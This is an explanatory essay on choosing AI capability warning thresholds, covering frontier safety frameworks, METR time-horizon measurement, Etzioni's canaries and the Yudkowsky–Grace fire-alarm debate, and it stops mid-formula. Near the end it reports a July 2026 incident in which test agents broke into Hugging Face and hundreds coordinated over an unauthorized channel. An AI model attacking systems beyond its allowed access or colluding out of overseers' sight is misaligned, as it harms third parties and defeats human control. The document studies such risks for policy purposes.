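# Choosing AI warning thresholds in advance, and the record of thresholds being reached early

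## What is an AI warning threshold?

An AI warning threshold is a level of AI capability, chosen before any model reaches it, at which people agree to start worrying or to act. It is lower than the level at which serious harm becomes possible, so that people have time to prepare after a model crosses it. AI companies have included capability levels in their policies since 2023. People disagree about how low to set a warning threshold and whether to wait for one before worrying.

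The policies are called frontier safety frameworks. Each is a published document in which a developer of the most advanced ("frontier") models links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will have in place for them. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

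### One example, from capability to warning time

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) examines in detail the case of a future model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. (Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind these policies, and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic.) Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer of them want to. A model that could replace the expert would provide that expertise to anyone who already wanted to make one.

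The capability here is interactive advice, which means answering questions, looking at a photograph of a failed step, and working out what went wrong. A model's capabilities include everything it can do when someone makes a serious effort to draw it out, which may be much more than it does in ordinary use.

The danger threshold is the level of that capability at which serious harm becomes possible unless safeguards are already in place. Karnofsky imagines a person with a college education but no deep relevant experience, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model has crossed the threshold if its help would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

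Nobody can directly check whether a model has reached this threshold, because a decisive test would require people to build and release weapons. Developers instead rely on indicators, which are measurements that suggest how close the model is to the threshold. One possible indicator is the share of laboratory troubleshooting questions that the model answers as well as an expert.

A warning threshold might then be the point at which the model matches experts on those written questions but still can't help a novice complete the practical work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its danger thresholds "critical capability levels" and its warning thresholds "alert thresholds", which the company sets "marginally earlier". METR's template policy for less advanced developers has a similar pair, "pre-hazard" and "hazardous capability" thresholds.

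Response time is how long the safeguards take to prepare. In the weapons case, the developer has to make the model's refusals hold up against jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. It also has to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can train the refusals away. This work is slow, and Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

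Warning time is the time between reaching the two thresholds, and the warning threshold works only if this is at least as long as the response time. If the safeguards take nine months and models take a year to get from answering the written questions to guiding a novice, the developer finishes three months early. But if models take only six months, the developer has a dangerous model for three months before it can secure it.

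Developers also lose some of the warning time because they test at intervals, and a model can cross a threshold the day after a test. Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds mainly to flag that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, which is a narrower aim than leaving enough time to build safeguards. The company promises a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold, but gives no figure for how long the plan would take to carry out.

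In April 2026 Google DeepMind added another kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level", which is easy to mistake for a warning threshold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post the company updated when it added the level, presents it as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. It marks the point where a model could do significant but not severe harm, so it is a danger threshold for a lesser harm. It may or may not give useful warning of severe harm.

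### What a usable threshold contains

A threshold that people can act on has four parts: the capability, the test for it, the response, and the person who decides.

Developers choose the capability by working backwards from the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes identifying plausible routes to harm, then setting the capability level that matters, then designing tests that show when a model is approaching it. Small differences in wording could mean that a model reaches one company's threshold and not another's. Anthropic defines the novice as someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, while G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, assumes only introductory biology. If a developer promises to act when a model scores 80 percent on some biology exam, but doesn't name a capability, nobody will be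 able to say what a malicious user can now do that they couldn't do before the model reached that score.

Karnofsky describes several ways to test whether a model has reached a threshold, ranging from the ideal to the affordable. Near the ideal end, novices with and without the model attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hard parts of weapon-making but use a harmless stand-in. This is informative, expensive and slow. In the next option, a human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel, which shows where novices get stuck and produces transcripts that researchers can turn into automatic tests. The most affordable option is a plain question set, the most common method when he wrote. A threshold can look rigorous even if it has no test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Anthropic defined its higher threshold for AI research in fairly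 precise numerical terms, as a dramatic acceleration in the rate of progress, but didn't indicate how it would measure that acceleration. Two honest observers could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

In Karnofsky's example, the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If it can't do both, it should neither release nor keep the model. Without a response agreed beforehand, staff would start negotiating what the threshold means only after a model reached it, probably close to a release date. Google DeepMind's first framework, as Karnofsky noted, left the choice of safeguards for each level to be made case by case. The 2026 version recommends a level of security for each danger threshold but still allows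 the company to choose the specific safeguards once a model gets there. This is reasonable because nobody knows today what will protect a model far more advanced than current ones, but it means the company starts part of its response only after the danger has arrived.

Test results are rarely clean, so a person or body needs the authority to declare the threshold reached and hold back a product. Of the three company policies that Karnofsky reviewed, two brought the board or the wider company into key decisions. Google DeepMind assigns the judgment to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. If no decider is named, nobody is responsible for judging an ambiguous result, and a company with a launch planned will tend to go ahead with it.

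### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a warning given when there is no danger. In the weapons example, the exam questions might have leaked into the training data, so the model scores like an expert by reciting memorized answers, but a novice who relies on it still fails in the lab. Tests can also miss a real danger. Testers prompt the model poorly, it does badly, and the developer releases it. Users with better prompts or more tools then get it to do what the testers could not. Karnofsky describes both problems, and to reduce misses he proposes giving skilled researchers the time and resources to get the best performance they can from the model.

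The cheap tests produce false alarms by design because they are easier than the task that matters. A model that fails them very probably can't guide a novice, but passing is only weak evidence that it can. Once models pass, the developer has to run the expensive tests or treat the alarm as real.

Lowering the warning threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. A miss is much worse, since it could kill people, while a false alarm wastes money and delays a product. But a threshold can be too low, because people who have experienced enough false alarms start ignoring warnings, including real ones.

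It is also hard to tell afterwards which of these has happened. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the warning may have been needless or it may have prevented an attack. Google DeepMind allows itself to update an alert threshold when analysis shows that the model is still distant from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is sensible recalibration, but a company that didn't want to act would do the same, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

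### Forecasts and thresholds

A threshold can be tied to a response, as in "If a model can guide a novice through building a weapon, we will not release it without these safeguards." People can keep or break this commitment, and they can set the threshold well or badly, but it doesn't predict when a model will reach the threshold, so the passing of a date can't prove it wrong. "A model will be able to guide a novice through building a weapon by 2030" is a forecast, and it will be wrong if no model can do this by then.

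This is a large part of the appeal. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it never can sign the same promise, as Karnofsky points out: the first expects important safeguards soon, and the second expects to pay for little beyond some testing. (Such promises are called if-then commitments.)

The two signatories' disagreement still affects where they would set the threshold. A warning threshold's usefulness depends on how much time is left after it is reached, and they have to forecast that time. The signatory who expects slow progress will want the threshold close to the danger, and the one who expects the indicator to double every few months will want it much further back. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its first framework, it promised to run its tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level, and deciding how often that is requires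 some view of the speed of progress. Under the current framework, the company may test more often or move its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate".

A developer can only partly avoid forecasting by promising to stop at the danger threshold until safeguards are ready, because in the weapons case the danger of theft begins as soon as the weights exist, before any release. A warning threshold shortens the forecast. Estimating how many months separate an existing model from a somewhat better one is usually easier than estimating the decade in which either will appear.

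### The measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Benchmarks are quick and cheap to run and give a rough ranking of models, but they are poor at showing how much models differ in ability. A rise from 60 to 70 percent may reflect a trivial improvement or the gain of the one skill that was missing.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators have used it as a stand-in for capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and that Executive Order 14110 in the United States set reporting thresholds at 10^26. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas a finished model can only be tested afterwards. But better prompting or new tools can make a model more capable without changing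 its training compute. Regulators would ideally limit risk itself, but risk is harder to assess than compute or capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defends capability thresholds partly on the ground that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk.

The third measure, METR's time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies this measure on the grounds that AI agents often have the knowledge for each step but fail to string many steps together, and that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether a model will complete it.

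METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays people skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
2. It runs the model on the same tasks, six attempts at each.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
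4. It reads off the task length at which the curve passes through 50 percent, or 80 percent.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the formula in a technical note by METR (2026): the horizon at success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80 percent comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if β is 1, and of only seven and a half minutes if β is 0.5.

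The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, but it is often misread as how long a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon also depends on the type of task. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, so a figure from software work can't simply be applied to a novice's work in a laboratory.

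The serious problem for thresholds is imprecise measurement. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If someone had set a threshold at eight hours, nobody could have said whether the model was over it. The same author is much more confident in the slope of the long-run trend than in any single model's value, and Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, also advises policymakers to watch the slope. That advice is good for forecasting but hard to apply to thresholds, because a threshold is a point on the scale.

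The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

METR has also warned since May 2026 that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it released an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title of that post describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially,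 but models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. If he is right, a research threshold set in METR's hours would tend to be reached too early and raise a false alarm. The error might be smaller for a danger such as hacking, where a computer can often check whether the real task succeeded, as it can in the benchmark.

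## Should we wait for a stated capability before worrying?

A test score can mislead in either direction, so some people prefer to watch for milestones that anyone could recognize. In February 2020, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed four such milestones in an MIT Technology Review article, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He called them canaries, after the birds that coal miners carried to warn them of bad air. None had been reached, so he thought it too early to worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

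Oren Etzioni's canaries, or warning signs, were a machine that formulates its own learning problems, a car that drives as well as a person, an AI doctor, and a machine that can hold a substantive conversation. He left out victories at games such as Go because human engineers had framed the problem and designed the solution. He also left out the full Turing test, in which a person can't tell whether they are talking to a human or a computer, because a machine that passed it would already be at human level and the warning would come too late. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, reprints his article in full and answers it passage by passage.

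In Stanford HAI's October 2020 interview *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, Etzioni said he had tired of arguing about when human-level AI would arrive. He would say it was a long way off, someone else would say it could come in five years, and neither could prove it. A list of milestones gave both of them something to observe. He added that none of these milestones, which he called canaries, had been reached yet, but that this was no reason to be complacent.

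### The argument in premises

Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, brought the article to the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter wrote out its implicit argument roughly like this:

1. The chance that human-level AI arrives within a couple of decades is trivial.
2. Before it arrives, canaries will collapse and show that it may be near.
3. Once a canary collapses, there will be ample time to design robust off-switches and to identify red lines that AI should not cross.
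4. Therefore AI poses no more than a trivial risk to humanity's existence.

If the warning signs always appear early enough to act on, we can wait for them without knowing when human-level AI will arrive. The claim that it is decades away matters only if the signs might not appear in time, and then that claim alone has to justify waiting.

Etzioni defended the claim that human-level AI is far off mainly by listing what AI couldn't do in 2020, and surveys of researchers don't settle the matter. Grace and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Respondents who were asked instead about automating every occupation gave a combined forecast of 121 years. They had first answered questions about individual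 jobs, which may have pushed their forecast later. Still, a forecast that moves by 77 years depending on how the question is asked can't show that the chance of early arrival is trivial.

Etzioni had a similar dispute earlier, when he answered the surveys in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with his own survey. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that the book was influential because of its clear explanation, which Etzioni hadn't addressed.

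*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists several credible reasons to expect a long wait: a shortage of computing power around 2028, the difficulty of giving models lasting memory, and the scarcity of training data from the best human performers. These reasons justify giving late dates a good share of the probability, but the chance of an early date is still not negligible.

Etzioni compared people who wanted to prepare for an unlikely disaster to Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should act as if God exists because the loss from being wrong is infinite. An argument like that can justify almost anything, including the opposite action. According to the LessWrong rebuttal, people buckle their seatbelts and insure their houses against events less likely than the early arrival of human-level AI. That seems right, because the problem with Pascal's argument arises when the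 probability is minuscule, and Etzioni never showed that the probability of human-level AI arriving early was that small.

The claim that canaries will come first is easier to defend than it seems, because AI that matched people at everything would be able to drive, practise medicine and converse. It therefore couldn't arrive before Etzioni's milestones were technically within reach, but it might arrive at the same time. According to the rebuttal, nobody has data on the order in which future capabilities will appear, and Etzioni based his order on intuition.

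So the argument depends on having ample time between the canary and human-level AI. The rebuttal accepts that a machine able to formulate its own learning problems would be a real canary, and for the same reason expects human-level AI to follow soon after. An AI doctor able to handle "a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances", as Etzioni required, would also need much of the general ability that the canary was supposed to precede. Reaching a milestone this hard would be convincing evidence, but it may leave little time to act.

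Etzioni didn't estimate how much warning there would be or how long a response would take. The rebuttal compares waiting for a stated capability to waiting for a local epidemic before funding a public health agency. The analogy is fair about the need to prepare, but it assumes that people know what to prepare for AI, as they do for epidemics.

### Better reasons to wait

People who start early may prepare for the wrong kind of AI, because safety research built around one design may be useless for the next. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). They write that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

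A commenter on the LessWrong rebuttal reasonably objected that safety researchers might learn which of several routes to human-level AI would produce a system that people can use safely, which is useful to know only before developers have gone far down one of them. The danger of misdirected work isn't much of a reason to do nothing, though it is a reason to choose early projects carefully and perhaps to favour ones that would help with many kinds of AI.

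False alarms also damage credibility. Etzioni told Stanford HAI that throughout his 30 years in the field, people had always had inflated hopes for some method. Examples go back to the 1950s, with a program that proved theorems in logic, and include expert systems and, in 2020, OpenAI's then-new language model GPT-3. Someone who had issued a warning each time would have lost people's attention long ago.

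Recent public attention is harder to interpret. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and how public discussion then moved on as people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. The warnings may have worn people out, or the products may have been useful, but neither explanation would show that the warnings were false.

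### Waiting for observed harm

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed case for learning from harm in practice. They see AI as a powerful technology like electricity or the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades. Better methods come first, then products built on them, and then people and organizations slowly change how they work. They think benefits and risks arise primarily when people deploy AI, so a threshold based on a laboratory test applies at the wrong stage.

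One example is GPT-4's reported score in the top 10 percent on the bar exam. The exam rewards remembering the law, which is what language models do best, so a high score is little evidence that a model could do a lawyer's job. Another example is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when the company tested it, but hospitals that used it found that it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly "predicting" a diagnosis that someone had already made.

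On this view, regulators should respond as dangerous uses appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes and automated trading probably contributed, regulators introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor also think there will usually be time to respond, because AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes would do the most harm. A study they cite found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

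They returned to the subject in May 2026 with the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. It answers a writer who agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far but wanted limits on what companies could release, because of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Downes, a commentator who disagrees with much of the essay, quotes its main objections, which are that extraordinary measures restrict people "based on anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones", burden people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

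Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, by reducing their uncertainty and building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, Narayanan concludes about catastrophic risk, "We have work to do but we're on track."

Learning from harm works well when the harm is small enough to recover from. Most share prices recovered within the hour after the Flash Crash, but a rule change can't reverse the release of a pathogen. People also have to find out about the harm to learn from it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that companies may leave serious incidents unreported under European law. It cites two incidents that came to light late, one involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May 2026, and a breach of an Australian government health portal that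 June.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The incident is evidence both for and against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The agents caused harm during testing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that risk comes mainly from deployment. But the damage was limited, and developers and governments learned something from it that no forecast had made vivid.

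*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but fairly objects that this doesn't make the technology normal. *Radical Optionality* adds that when experts disagree about what is coming, delay is risky too. Neither point shows that a particular restriction is justified, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that drastic measures would do real damage if AI turns out to be normal.

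### Why there might be no alarm

Waiting for a stated capability before worrying assumes that people will act when AI reaches it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected that assumption in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with human-level ability across the board.

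Yudkowsky described a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five never reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75 percent of the time. When a student was with two actors who pretended not to care, that fell to 10 percent. His explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky over nothing, so each person tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, who are also trying to appear calm.

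He argued that a fire alarm solves this problem. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But when one rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so people can walk out without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky did not expect a clear warning sign before AGI. The people closest to a breakthrough often can't see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Most researchers know less than the leading team, so AGI would seem distant to them even when that team had almost built it.

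Researchers also judge how far off a capability is by how hard their work feels, and it always feels hard. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. Researchers' work still felt hard, because companies pay them to work on problems that a student can't solve in a week.

And people can always explain a milestone away. Some had expected that beating the world chess champion would require real progress toward general intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, much of what they learned was that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Yudkowsky considered that conclusion reasonable, but a skeptic can draw the same conclusion about any milestone short of AGI.

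After a panel of well-known researchers at a conference agreed that AGI was very far off, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers: a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a high score on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in language.

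The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone can collect cases of experts who were surprised by a success or who promised breakthroughs that nobody delivered. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by claiming that "fifty years away" feels the same to the person saying it whether or not it is true. If so, the forecast is little evidence in either direction, and he still needs a reason to act now. He borrows one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If we knew that aliens would land in 30 years, we would start preparing today, or at least work out what could safely wait.

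In the essay, Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about people who promise to act later. He noticed that people who donated to MIRI one year tended to donate again the next, while those who planned to donate "next year" often still had the same plan a year later. He suggested that anyone who sincerely meant to work on AI safety later should spend a couple of hours every six months writing the best plan they could, and publish it.

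### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who also led the 2017 survey, thinks that Yudkowsky misunderstood fire alarms. In "Beyond Fire Alarms", Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm also ringing. The person alone gets up to investigate, while the person surrounded by calm actors stays put. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant. Some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and the alarm. Grace is cautious about how well anyone has established why. Even so, alarms don't free people from social pressure as reliably as Yudkowsky's account requires.

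She thinks that when alarms do work, they work for several reasons. They wake people up, make an unbearable noise, and give nervous people a reason to leave that they can cite besides their own fear. In a school or dormitory, an authority has also already decided that everyone must leave when the alarm sounds.

The original experiment is ambiguous too. Students who stayed in the smoke said afterwards that they had taken it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, not fire, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Embarrassment also doesn't easily explain an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, in which people were slower to help a stranger in distress if they believed that others could hear him too, even though those others couldn't see what they did.

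Grace thinks concern builds gradually. In a fire, for example, one person asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another sniffs, and a third goes to look. Scientists and governments acted on the hole in the ozone layer and the risks of recombinant DNA without any single event that convinced everyone. Social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it. She therefore thinks people should correct for their bias toward calm and weigh the evidence as it comes, rather than decide that no evidence will ever be clear enough and rush to act now.

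A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* replied that Grace had shown only that natural alarms are rare. Yudkowsky could agree and add that this is bad news, because it would mean nobody has built a way for people to recognize a danger together. Grace admits in a note that she expects coordinated action on AI to come late, and suspects it will be too late.

They disagree less about thresholds. Grace points out that people build fire alarms. Someone decides before there is a fire how much smoke should set one off and what everyone must do, and writing that rule doesn't make the author look frightened. She suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks before social pressure sets in, getting respected authorities to agree on the response, and publicizing how close models are to the benchmarks. A warning threshold with a response attached is an alarm of this kind, and Yudkowsky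 explains in his essay why nobody should expect one to appear without that work.

### What happened to the four canaries

Etzioni's canaries had no such rule behind them. He named the milestones, but nobody had the job of declaring one reached.

His favourite warning sign was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. It would have to choose what to learn, label the data and define the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. People did all of this in 2020, and he compared machine learning to baby penguins "fishing" when their parents catch, chew and deliver the fish.

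By late 2026, AI agents do much of that work. In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an automated research intern that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while "people still set our research priorities". In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The canary has collapsed if it only requires a machine to write the code and define the loss function. Etzioni's comparison with a person deciding to learn to drive suggests that the machine must also choose a problem worth solving, and by that standard the canary has not collapsed, though it is closer to doing so. Its collapse would also leave less time to respond than that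 of any other canary, since AI that can do AI research could speed up later advances.

Etzioni's canary for self-driving cars required human-level driving, including in unusual situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in a study by Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human benchmarks and estimated 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The cars therefore seem to have passed the test on safety in the areas where they operate. But Waymo chooses those areas, and its remote staff give guidance in situations the software can't handle. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. A human driver who could work only in approved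 areas wouldn't count as fully competent, so whether the cars have met Etzioni's standard is open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight Institute essay cites self-driving cars as evidence of slow progress, because safety limited how quickly companies could learn from real roads and the process took more than two decades.

An AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications, consult colleagues and cope with the unexpected. Google researchers tested an AI system's interviewing in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu and colleagues, 2024). Actors playing patients consulted either the system or one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, across 149 scenarios. The system diagnosed more accurately than the doctors, and specialists rated it higher on 28 of 32 measures. However, the doctors were working in an unfamiliar format, and physical examinations weren't possible.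 In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some existing prescriptions without a doctor. Etzioni's threshold hasn't been reached, because no system does the whole job. It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap is due to a lack of ability and how much to a lack of permission.

Driving has the same problem. Regulators may keep a capable system out of hospitals or off the roads, in which case a warning threshold based on deployment won't be reached when the capability arrives. But a company that gets a self-driving car or an AI doctor approved will have had to solve some safety problems first, which might help with more capable systems.

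Etzioni's fourth canary was a limited Turing test. He said it would collapse if Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic. He had told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit in his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa said it didn't know. He based the example on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a word such as "it" refers to.

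Models had largely beaten the Winograd schemas before Etzioni published. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* noted that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had raised the best language-model score from 63 to 71 percent, against about 92 percent for people. In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi and colleagues at Etzioni's own institute reported 90.1 percent on the original schemas. They suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the wording, and built a harder set on which the best model got 79.1 percent and people got 94. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Kocijan and colleagues accepted that models had beaten the test, but not that they had common sense.

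Conversation followed soon after, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It could discuss a rich topic at length. Etzioni had also told Stanford HAI that he would start a proper Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and chat about the weather afterwards. GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section and 700 on mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people talked for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a persona.

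At least this canary has collapsed, by Etzioni's own wording. Skeptics can reply that fluent conversation turned out to require less understanding than he supposed, as chess had, and they may be right. But he chose the milestone because he thought it would mean something, and a milestone is useless as a warning if people discount it only after it has been reached.

### How much time is ample?

Nearly four years have passed since ChatGPT's release without general agreement that human-level AI has arrived. This partly supports Etzioni, because a canary did give years of notice, while the LessWrong rebuttal had expected very little. It also weakens Yudkowsky's stronger claim that the situation would look much the same until the end, since people have far more evidence now than they did in 2017.

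Etzioni wanted that time used to build robust off-switches and agree on red lines, and that work remains unfinished. METR reported that in the July 2026 incident, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized channel, and about 700 joined the attack. The incident shows that a leading developer could still lose track of its agents years after AI had reached the conversation threshold. It doesn't show that people can't switch such systems off, since OpenAI did eventually contain the agents.

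That collapse also failed to start a general response, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Concern has grown unevenly, as Grace describes. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a reader who had followed the subject for years describes being intellectually persuaded in 2022, doing little about it, and feeling the danger only after the Hugging Face attack. One account can't establish how most people react, but it is a reminder that any delay in acting after a canary collapses reduces the time left.

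Someone who wants to wait therefore most needs to show that the warning will leave enough time to respond, and evidence about canaries alone can't show that. Yudkowsky asked for much the same thing in his alien example, a schedule of what to start and how long before the landing to start it, but Etzioni's article doesn't include one.

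## How early must a warning threshold be set?

A warning threshold must be low enough that if people start preparing when models reach it, they will be ready by the time models reach the danger threshold. If the indicator grows at a steady rate, a short formula gives the highest warning threshold that leaves enough time, but using it requires knowing the growth rate, which is the hard part.

### Working back from the danger

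Suppose an indicator doubles every d months. L months contain L/d doublings, so in that time the indicator multiplies by 2^(L/d). Let D be the danger threshold and L the response time. The indicator has to reach the warning threshold, W, exactly L months before it reaches D, which means that W × 2^(L/d) = D, and therefore

W = D / 2^(L/d)

The warning threshold is half the danger threshold if the response takes one doubling time, and a quarter if it takes two.

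This example uses an invented danger threshold of a 160-hour time horizon, about four weeks of full-time human work. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at that level. If safeguards take 12 months to prepare and time horizons double every 7 months, time horizons grow about 3.3-fold during the preparation, so the warning threshold is about 49 hours.

But if they really double every 4 months, models get from 49 to 160 hours in about 7 months, when the developer still has 5 months of work left. If they double every 89 days, the warning is only about 5 months. To get a full year's warning, the developer would have needed to set the threshold at about 20 hours in the 4-month case and about 9 hours in the 89-day case. The table shows how many months of warning each threshold gives at each rate of growth.

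| Warning threshold | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 hours | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 20 hours | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 9 hours | 29 | 16 | 12 |

The shortfall does not depend on the invented danger threshold of 160 hours. The warning time is the planned response time multiplied by the actual doubling time and divided by the assumed one, so a developer who expects a doubling time of 7 months and gets 4 has four sevenths of the time it planned for. D does affect where W should be set. If Naam is right that benchmark hours greatly overstate the real research a model can do, D should be higher, and W rises in proportion.

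The developer also has to allow for the gap between tests, G. Adding it to the response time gives
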